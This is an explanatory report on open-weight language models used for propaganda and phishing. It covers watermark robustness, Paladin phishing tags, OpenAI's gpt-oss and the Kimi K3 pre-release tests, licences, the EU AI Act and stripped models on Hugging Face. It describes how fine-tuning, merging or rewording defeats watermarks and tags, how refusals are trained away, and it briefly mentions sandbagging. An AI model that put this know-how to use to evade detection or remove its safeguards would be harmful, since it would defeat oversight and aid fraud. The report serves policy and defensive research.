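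Suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which 140 are green, and the green list contains half the vocabulary. Unmarked text of that length would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The 40 extra green tokens give a z-score of about 5.7, which unmarked text would reach about eight times in a billion.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts using a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. The ones they missed were mostly predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised, where the software had few real choices in which to hide a pattern.

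### Short posts and reworded text

Short posts are harder to identify because random variation matters more in a small sample. If 70% of the tokens in a 30-token post are green, z is only 2.2. About 2% of unmarked posts of that length would have at least as many green tokens, so a platform that flagged every post with a score this high would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million 30-token posts written by people. With the same share of green tokens, a text needs about 100 tokens, or 75 words, to reach a z of 4. A text of fewer than 16 tokens can't reach it even if every token is green.

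Light editing does little to hide the watermark in a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a version of the watermark that uses only green tokens. Someone who knew the lists and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens would still leave a z of about 6.3. But a second language model can change the text much more by rewording every sentence.

Outsiders who don't know a watermark's secret rule have trouble telling whether a text carries it. Desyatirikov (2026) reports in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic says Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark. By 8 November, Anthropic listed older models as marked too. Desyatirikov tried ten versions of a published test on one of the marked models and found no sign of a watermark. A redesigned test found a suggestive pattern, but the result was inconclusive because the model had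 refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were unevenly spread. A newsroom that wants to check a suspicious article therefore needs access to the company's detector.

### Training the watermark into the weights

The standard watermark comes from the software that picks the tokens, not from the model's weights. The provider of a closed model runs both, but people who download a model choose their own software and can leave the watermark out.

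Researchers have therefore tried to train models to favour green tokens even without that software. In the most common method, one copy of a model writes text with an ordinary watermark, and a second copy learns to imitate that text. The developer then publishes only the second copy.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, first systematically tested whether such marks survive what users normally do to open models. Compressing a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 to fit on a smaller computer barely weakened the mark. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary web text cut the detection rate from 99% to 35% after 500 training steps and to 22% after 2,500, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human text. Each rate came from only 100 texts, so it could be off by several points, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

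Two newer methods have higher detection rates to begin with. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model and the detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has learned. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each token. The change favours one of several green lists depending on the meaning of the preceding text. A reworded sentence keeps roughly the same meaning, so more of the pattern survives.

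| Test | Wrongly flagged | Detected at release | Detected after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 99% | 35% after 500 steps on web text, 22% after 2,500 |
| Xue and colleagues | 1% | 92% | 43% after 300 steps on maths, 17% after 1,500 |
| Bakshi and colleagues | 1% | Over 99% | 100% on news text and 70% on answers to instructions, after training to follow instructions |

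The rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models, training material and thresholds. Bakshi and colleagues' figures are the most encouraging, but they come from one common and fairly gentle kind of fine-tuning. When they trained the model further on general web text, detection also declined, though more slowly than with the older methods they tested.

When another language model reworded the text, Xue and colleagues detected only 32% of texts, while Bakshi and colleagues detected 91% with Llama 2 and 79% with a Mistral model. Again, the tests used different models for the rewording.

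OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original, so the developer has to keep the original secret and can't use the method for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The score also has no fixed distribution for unmarked text, so nobody can calculate a false-positive probability, such as eight in a billion, from it.

Users also often merge models by averaging their weights, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) simulated merging during training, much as TAR simulates tampering. With one popular merging method, this raised watermark detection by 25 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

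*MarkTune* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment, reporting that its mark, which is also trained into the weights, withstands realistic text editing and attacks on the weights. The other results suggest that such claims depend heavily on how much retraining a test includes.

### What an investigator could learn from a weak mark

If the model that Dougan wanted to fine-tune on TASS articles had carried a watermark, the training would probably have weakened it most in news articles, the kind of text he was publishing. This could have happened even if he didn't know the watermark existed.

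But the detection rates above are for single texts, most of them about 200 tokens long, and an investigator may have a whole website. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced the share of green tokens to 52%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One article of 700 tokens would have a z of about 1.1, which could easily occur by chance. A hundred such articles, roughly the number DCWeekly published every day, would contain 70,000 tokens and have a combined z of about 10.6.

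In such a large sample, a slogan that happens to consist of green tokens and appears in every article will raise the score even if people wrote the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated phrase only once. It would also be sensible for the investigator to run the detector on similar articles that people wrote.

A clear result could show which model the operators used. When Xue and colleagues marked three models, each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'. Such marks might have shown whether CopyCop's French articles came from Llama or Mistral, but they wouldn't have identified Dougan, because every downloaded copy of a model carries the same mark.

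### Paladin's hidden tag for phishing

A watermark marks harmless text, such as a hospital's letters, in the same way as fraudulent text. In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to mark only phishing. They trained models to add a hidden tag when asked for a phishing email and to write normally otherwise. A company would do this training before publishing the model's weights, and email services could then search incoming messages for the tag.

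In the simplest version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email" in the user's request. The tag is a zero-width space, an invisible character placed after "Dear" or "Subject". The email looks ordinary to a reader, but a filter can find the tag almost instantly.

Pang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, using phishing emails that Lin and colleagues had collected in their study of criminal chatbots. They compared three ways of training the models:

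- imitating examples of tagged phishing emails and ordinary text
- learning to prefer a tagged answer over an untagged one
- writing 12 answers to each request and earning a reward for those with the tag in the right place.

Imitation worked best when the request contained the trigger phrase, with the detector recognising nearly 100% of both phishing and harmless emails. The reward method exceeded 90% on both in its better settings. The preference method was erratic, and with Llama 3 it led the detector to label more than 80% of harmless emails as phishing.

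But a fraudster has little reason to type "phishing email", so the next test used requests that described such an email without naming it. The ranges below cover four settings for how much of the model the training could change. The last row shows ChatSpamDetector, an existing tool that uses a language model to detect phishing emails.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.4–14% | 1–5% | 1–8% |
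| Preference | 44–92% | 82–99% | 35–43% |
| Reward | 29–43% | 37–55% | 30–36% |
| ChatSpamDetector | 81% | 82% | 44% |

The imitation method almost completely failed, because the models had learned to react to a phrase rather than to phishing. With the preference method, Llama 3 tagged nearly all phishing emails, but it also tagged most harmless ones, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it could recognise phishing. In most of the other cases, ChatSpamDetector caught more phishing than the hidden tag did, although it took five to seven minutes on a test that the tag detector finished in under a second.

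Many real requests would be harder still. A request for a conference invitation, like those in the German university experiment, gives a model little sign that the sender is lying.

Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned the tagged models on 250 untagged phishing emails, which reduced detection of the zero-width space by more than 30 percentage points. A subtler tag, hidden in the choice of words, was barely affected, but finding it requires running a language model on every email, which the researchers consider impractical at scale. They assumed an attacker with little data and computing power, and acknowledge that anyone who learns about a tag can easily remove it by fine-tuning. Keeping a tag secret would be difficult if every email service had to know what to look for.

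Aremu, Baser and colleagues (2026) tested Paladin and similar schemes in *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* and concluded that attackers could make existing tags entirely ineffective.

### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors look for signs of AI writing in unmarked text. They are trained on examples of human and AI writing, so their error rates apply only to text similar to those examples. Unlike a good watermark detector, they can't compare a text with what chance would produce, and detection gets harder as models write more like people.

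Error rates for text detectors vary so much between tests that no single figure describes how reliable they are now. The detectors tried on the fox8 botnet either missed the bots or flagged far too many ordinary accounts, while a controlled study that Xiong and colleagues cite reported more than 98% accuracy.

If AI text is rare, even a good detector can flag more human text than AI text. Suppose a language model wrote 1,000 of 100,000 comments and people wrote the rest. A detector that catches 90% of the AI comments and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones will flag 900 AI comments and 990 human ones, so a platform that deleted every flagged comment would remove more human comments than AI ones.

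Someone wrongly accused of using a language model may find it hard to prove that they wrote the text themselves. A student can lose a grade because of a false accusation, and GPTZero's developers have warned against using its results to punish students. In politics, a false result gives people an excuse to dismiss a real protester as a bot.

Correctly identifying a text as AI-written can also mislead, because many people use AI to translate a complaint or tidy up their English, and the complaint may be entirely true. For phishing, it makes more sense to check whether an email is meant to trick someone than whether AI wrote it. ChatSpamDetector does this. The same approach can catch scams written by hand, but in Pang and colleagues' tests it often mistook ordinary emails for phishing.

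### Who would be caught

Marking is most likely to catch careless people, such as the operators of fox8 and CopyCop, who published a model's refusals and notes by mistake. People who miss errors like these probably won't test their articles for an invisible pattern or retrain a model to remove it.

Watermarks on closed models could also help against criminal chatbots, because many of them, like Xanthorox, secretly resell a closed model. If a provider watermarks everything its model writes, scam emails written with the chatbot will contain the mark, even when the seller uses a stolen API key. If the emails are long enough and nobody has reworded them, the provider could then confirm that they came from its model and search its logs for the customer.

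An operator who knows about watermarks can choose a model without one. Developers can't add watermarks to copies that people have already downloaded, and the persuasion experiments suggest that those older models write well enough for propaganda. To detect such an operator, platforms have to rely on other evidence, such as how the operator's accounts behave.

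## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so only tests done before release can change the decision to publish them. OpenAI published unusually detailed tests with gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025. The tests covered biological weapons and hacking, but not propaganda or fraud.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

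Developers have usually reported how often an open-weight model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this rate describes only the released version, which an attacker can alter. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for harmful use and measured how dangerous it became. They did not publish the altered weights.

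The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could remove the model's refusals and train it to be better at biology or hacking. Removing the refusals was easy. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on tests of general ability.

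OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the decision to publish:

1. Could an attacker raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability? In biology, this means giving people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, one way to qualify is to automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
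2. Would the release significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and answered no to the first question. The company also answered no to the second.

| Test | Human score | gpt-oss-120b after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about making biological weapons | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts; about 0% before the training, because it refused |
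| Practical laboratory knowledge | 63% (strong expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% (strong expert) | Below |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on small simulated networks | None | 0% without help, the same as o3 |

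A "strong expert" here is one who scored better than about 80% of the experts tested. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below High, which made o3 a useful comparison. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

To answer the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI gave only gpt-oss the harmful training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with the other models. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already do.

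The answer also depended on timing, because the altered gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model on its tests. But Moonshot and Alibaba released stronger models while the testing was under way, and OpenAI then judged that these had caught up.

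Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten releases scores 3 points higher than the last, each step is small, but together they add 30 points. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. They also warn that an attacker might get more out of the model than they did, because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple.

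### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. For instance, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on procedures that had never been online, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed its six most urgent recommendations, but still objected that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to a different rating without seeing them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the rating depended heavily on the fourth, which involved correcting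 published laboratory procedures. One recommendation was to drop that test from the thresholds because it reflected real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed.

The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says this did not change its conclusions.

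Petropoulos and colleagues criticise OpenAI for deciding whether to release the model by an internal standard, against a changing baseline and without external oversight. The reviewers improved the tests but had no power to stop the release. OpenAI was still unusually open compared with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which, Petropoulos and colleagues note, released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

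### Why OpenAI did not test persuasion

OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous abilities used to include persuasion. The company removed it in April 2025, four months before it released gpt-oss. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explains that the rules now cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk must also be:

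- plausible
- measurable
- new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021
- immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the challenges it poses needed solutions across society. Persuasion arguably fails because governments and others ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, and because the damage usually builds up slowly enough for others to respond. It would be harder to argue that persuasion can't be measured, given the experiments with tens of thousands of people.

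The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even on its secondary list of risks that need more research. That list includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

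OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three measures to use against persuasion risks instead of testing for them. These measures work much better for ChatGPT than for a model that people can download.

| Measure | With a closed model | With gpt-oss on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for how the model should behave | OpenAI trains the model to follow them and can update it | A user can remove the training |
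| Limits on political campaigning and lobbying | OpenAI can close the accounts of people who break them | OpenAI can't see who breaks them |
| Investigations of misuse | OpenAI can search its records | OpenAI has no record of the requests |

The rules may still influence a company that wants to comply, and they give an inference provider a reason to drop a customer, but someone running a covert propaganda campaign has little reason to follow them.

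OpenAI tested how the unaltered gpt-oss-120b handled requests for hateful and extremist content. In a set of difficult conversations, 93% of its answers on extremism were acceptable under OpenAI's policies, as were 90% on non-violent hate and 83% on threatening harassment. Against known jailbreaks for abuse, disinformation and hate, 99% of its answers were acceptable. These results are useful to a company building a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to what a propagandist could get from gpt-oss, because the same researchers showed that the refusals can be removed. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed appeared after the release.

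A persuasion test probably wouldn't have changed the decision to publish gpt-oss. With some extra training, a far smaller Llama model had already matched a version of GPT-4o at changing people's opinions, so gpt-oss would have had to be much more persuasive to add much risk. But the test would have given later developers a figure to compare their models with. Without one, a gradual rise in persuasiveness across open releases could go unnoticed.

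### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, two government institutes, the UK's AISI and the American CAISI, tested its hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights came out.

In the first of two tests, Kimi K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

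The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, but cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

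Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker might not need to remove them to use the model for hacking.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | OpenAI, with some by SecureBio | Two government institutes |
| Version tested | The original and versions trained for harm | The version Moonshot served online |
| Subjects | Biology, hacking and AI research ability | Hacking |
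| Published standard for release | A general definition of High, without scores | None |
| Persuasion or fraud ability | Not tested | Not tested |

The institutes had no product to sell, which makes their results more independent than OpenAI's. But they ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not train it further to find the worst case, so their scores are better read as a minimum.

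Moonshot went further with its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model once its weights were released. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this account frank and unusual for a launch announcement, but noted that outsiders could not check the company's figures until it published the weights.

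The cut may achieve less than it appears to. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. An attacker who finds the new model too weak at hacking can therefore use the old one or try to retrain the new one. The approach would also be hard to apply to propaganda, because a model can learn to write it from ordinary news.

### Asking developers to strip their own models

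Tech Against Terrorism wants every developer of a leading open-weight model to try to remove the model's safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is highly capable, the organisation suggests a controlled release or no release. It argues that a competent team could run such a test in a few weeks, and said in 2026 that it knew of no developer that had published one for a major open-weight release.

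OpenAI published something close to a test of how well gpt-oss resists the removal of its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues reported that refusals fell almost to zero after further training, but they had a large budget and OpenAI's own training software. They did not report the least time, money or skill an attacker would need, which such a test should measure. A complete result would also include how much ability the model lost, because a model that no longer refuses but writes badly is less of a threat.

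Testing whether a new model's safeguards can be stripped usually does little to prevent propaganda and phishing, because stripped versions of similar models are already available. An operator who has a copy of Llama 3 loses nothing when a test shows that one more model can be stripped. Testing is more useful when a new model is clearly ahead of the others at something dangerous. Kimi K3, for example, got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, and no older open-weight model could substitute for it.

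The "already available" standard also loosens over time. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. A year later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached "Critical" capability, the level above High. A developer who promised only to stay behind the best closed model could now publish a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

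OpenAI's own rules allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Simple removal tests are cheap, but a university or a small company might be unable to afford a search for the worst case on OpenAI's scale. Requiring every developer to do such a search would give the largest companies an advantage. Limiting the requirement to the most capable models would avoid most of this problem. Published results could also help attackers, so Wallace and colleagues described their method only in general terms.

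### Releasing models in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes deciding how widely to share each model according to its risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe roughly three levels of access:

1. Anyone can download the weights. This would probably remain appropriate for most models.
2. Only verified researchers can download them, in the way that UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists.
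3. People can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

The restricted levels would be for models that exceed an agreed danger threshold but are still valuable to science. Government institutes such as AISI would help set the thresholds, together with specialists in areas such as chemical weapons.

One developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. The researchers conclude that developers need common standards, but any developer or country that stays out can undermine them.

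*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the lag AISI measured in hacking was 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months of most of 2025. Holding back a model for a few months may still be useful, because it gives software companies time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model privately. No comparable repair would protect readers from propaganda.

Under a tiered system, researchers would also lose some of the benefits of open weights. In a sandbox, scientists may not be able to look inside the model or keep a fixed copy, and a hospital couldn't put its patient records into a sandbox run by another company. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a verified researcher, and if that is the developer, it could turn away critics or a start-up that might become a competitor. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the system would need continuing funding and staff, and that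 some models might become too dangerous to offer at any level, leaving most of the world without access.

For malicious text, the main difficulty is setting the threshold. Models small enough to run on a home computer can already write persuasive arguments and phishing emails. A threshold low enough to restrict them would cover a large share of the open models in everyday use, including some that people have already downloaded. A threshold based on weapons or hacking would leave these small models at the most open level.

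Developers could also offer a model online before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did for 11 days with Kimi K3. During that period the developer can log requests, see whether customers are trying to run scams or fake accounts, and still withdraw the model. Eleven days is very little time to find a covert campaign, and several months would be more informative. But someone running such a campaign who knew the weights were coming could wait for them.

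## Rules for publishers, repositories and hosting services

Developers lose control of a model's weights when they publish them, but repositories and inference providers still handle the files. Governments can regulate these companies as well as the developers. Developers can also use a licence to attach conditions to the download.

### What a licence can forbid

Meta's terms for Llama forbid using the model for fraud, disinformation, spam, fake reviews or impersonation without consent. They also forbid users to pretend that a person wrote its output. Since Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, the terms have also forbidden removing the model's safety measures. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

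Many other developers use permissive licences. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, Alibaba used the same licence for many Qwen models, and DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences mainly require people who pass on copies to include the copyright notice and the licence text. Neither bans any use, although using a model for fraud is still a crime. The Open Source Initiative counts a system as open source only if people are free to use it for any purpose, so a model whose licence bans disinformation doesn't qualify.

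To enforce its terms against a covert operation such as CopyCop, Meta would have to:

1. find out that the operation uses Llama, although Meta receives no record of the requests
2. prove that the text came from Llama, which neither Recorded Future nor the French-language study managed to do conclusively
3. identify the person responsible
4. win a case in California, whose courts the licence names, against someone in Russia
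5. make sure that every copy is gone.

Dougan has made the third step easy by talking about his work in public. But a Californian judge can't send anyone to delete files from a server in Moscow, and Dougan could download the model again under another name. He is therefore in almost the same position as he would be under a permissive licence.

Meta's restrictions haven't kept people from removing Llama's safety measures. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories of modified models on Hugging Face, and 4,386 of them, about half, were based on Llama. Llama's popularity probably explains much of that share, and many of the models predate Meta's ban on removing safety measures.

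Users who are easy to find also ignore licences. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a follow-up to the study of criminal chatbots. Almost half used a model commercially when its licence didn't allow that. They advertised openly, and many charged their customers, so a developer could have found them far more easily than a propaganda network.

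A licence has more effect on a bank or a software company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect. The licence also gives a developer grounds for asking a repository to remove a stripped copy.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has lighter rules for general-purpose models whose developers publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. A model under more restrictive terms may not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

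| Who | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released earlier |
| The same, if the model doesn't qualify as open-source | Also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | The same |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk", open or closed | All of the above, plus testing for serious risks, reducing them, reporting incidents and securing the model | The same |
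| Company offering a system that generates text | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market |
| Organisation publishing AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
| Company offering a high-risk system, such as one meant to influence how people vote | Manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

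The dates in the last row come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The lighter treatment doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. That took roughly 7 × 10²³ calculations, about one-fourteenth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, is well above it. The strictest duties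 therefore cover the models most likely to help with hacking or weapons, but not the small ones that already write adequate propaganda.

People who remove a model's refusals usually take on none of its developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on those duties only if the modification requires more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals requires a tiny fraction of that.

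The duties to mark and disclose AI text also apply to open-source systems. They can apply to people outside the EU if the output is used in the EU, so a Russian network that publishes AI articles for French readers can break EU law. The Commission would have the same difficulty as Meta in acting against it. The disclosure rule also has a large exception for text that an editor has reviewed, and a network can claim this for every article. CopyCop's leftover notes would make that claim hard to believe, but a more careful operation wouldn't leave any.

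On 3 June 2026, the European Commission published a strategy to encourage open-source software. Sachiko Muto of the think tank OpenForum Europe praises it in a report by OpenUK, an industry body, but points out that it isn't binding and that related rules for public purchasing have been delayed.

### Stripped models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy covers models as well as text and images. It bans deceptive content, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which quotes the ban. It also restricts content that generates malicious code, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Lin and colleagues consider it a breach of the policy to upload a model without safeguards. Hugging Face apparently doesn't apply the policy that way, since thousands of these models remain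 available.

Lin and colleagues found that moderators rely on users to report such models rather than looking for them. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This gives the model's maker a chance to respond, but it may discourage people from reporting someone they think is a criminal. Hugging Face did disable downloads of GPT-4chan, but that model had attracted unusual attention.

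Researchers have tried to count the models in three studies. The most recent, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates originals from compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

| Study | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj, to September 2025 | Repositories with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
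| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |

The totals differ mainly because the studies define the models differently. The most downloaded model in Lin and colleagues' count, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary Mistral release that never had refusal training. Sokhansanj's search terms would have included some models made for fiction that may still refuse many requests.

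Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, a little more than the 38.4 million for one popular small Qwen model. One person can download a model many times, and a company's servers may do so automatically, so the number of downloads isn't the number of users. But Hugging Face provided no figure for about a tenth of the repositories, and the total leaves out copies on other sites.

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19%. In the category that included phishing scripts and other openly harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Removing a model's safeguards therefore makes more difference to a fraudster who asks directly for a scam than to a propagandist who wants a news article rewritten.

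### Can repositories remove them?

Removing an original model often leaves copies behind. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original, usually uploaded by someone else. About 1,800 of the copies came from one producer's 192 models, and without those the average falls to about 1.9. Some models may have no copies at all.

10a Labs thinks it would be easiest to intervene with the people who make compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, most of them just one, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. That may have made some models harder to find, though 10a Labs expects that other copies survive.

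Closing the other two accounts would affect people who don't use stripped models. One of the accounts had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which a small part were stripped. The accounts also wouldn't be especially hard to replace, since the compression software is public.

Models also spread to other repositories. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they had identified were also on at least one of five other sites, including 2,473 on the Chinese site OpenCSG and 1,670 on ModelScope, which is also Chinese. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, but this evidently hadn't kept all of them out. After Lin and colleagues told the sites about their findings, OpenCSG and another Chinese site, WiseModel, promised improvements.

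A ban can prompt people to make more copies. Pressure from payment companies quickly led the image-model site Civitai to ban models of real people, and 404 Media reports that users organised on the chat platform Discord to save the models. They soon uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another hosting site.

Lin and colleagues want repositories to look for unsafe models themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Their own software found such models by tracing which models and training data each new model came from. They checked a random sample of 84 models it flagged, and all of them lacked safeguards. A repository could use similar software to add warnings or require users to log in. But people could then hide a model's origins or leave out labels such as "uncensored", and the software would find fewer unsafe models.

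New stripped models are also appearing faster. A free tool released in November 2025 lets users remove a model's refusals with a single command, according to 10a Labs, so anyone who can't find a particular stripped model can now make one more easily. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to 338.

Deleting all stripped models would harm some legitimate work, such as security research, fiction and the study of toxic speech. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used stripped models and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. These proportions are rough because an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand. Sokhansanj suggests that developers could reduce demand for stripped models by letting users adjust a model's values and limits, so that people annoyed by needless refusals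 wouldn't have to choose a model that never refuses.

### Checking the customers of inference providers

Tech Against Terrorism proposes that inference providers make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Unlike a repository, a provider has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it could ask who they are and what they are building. No general rule in the US or the EU requires these checks specifically for stripped models.

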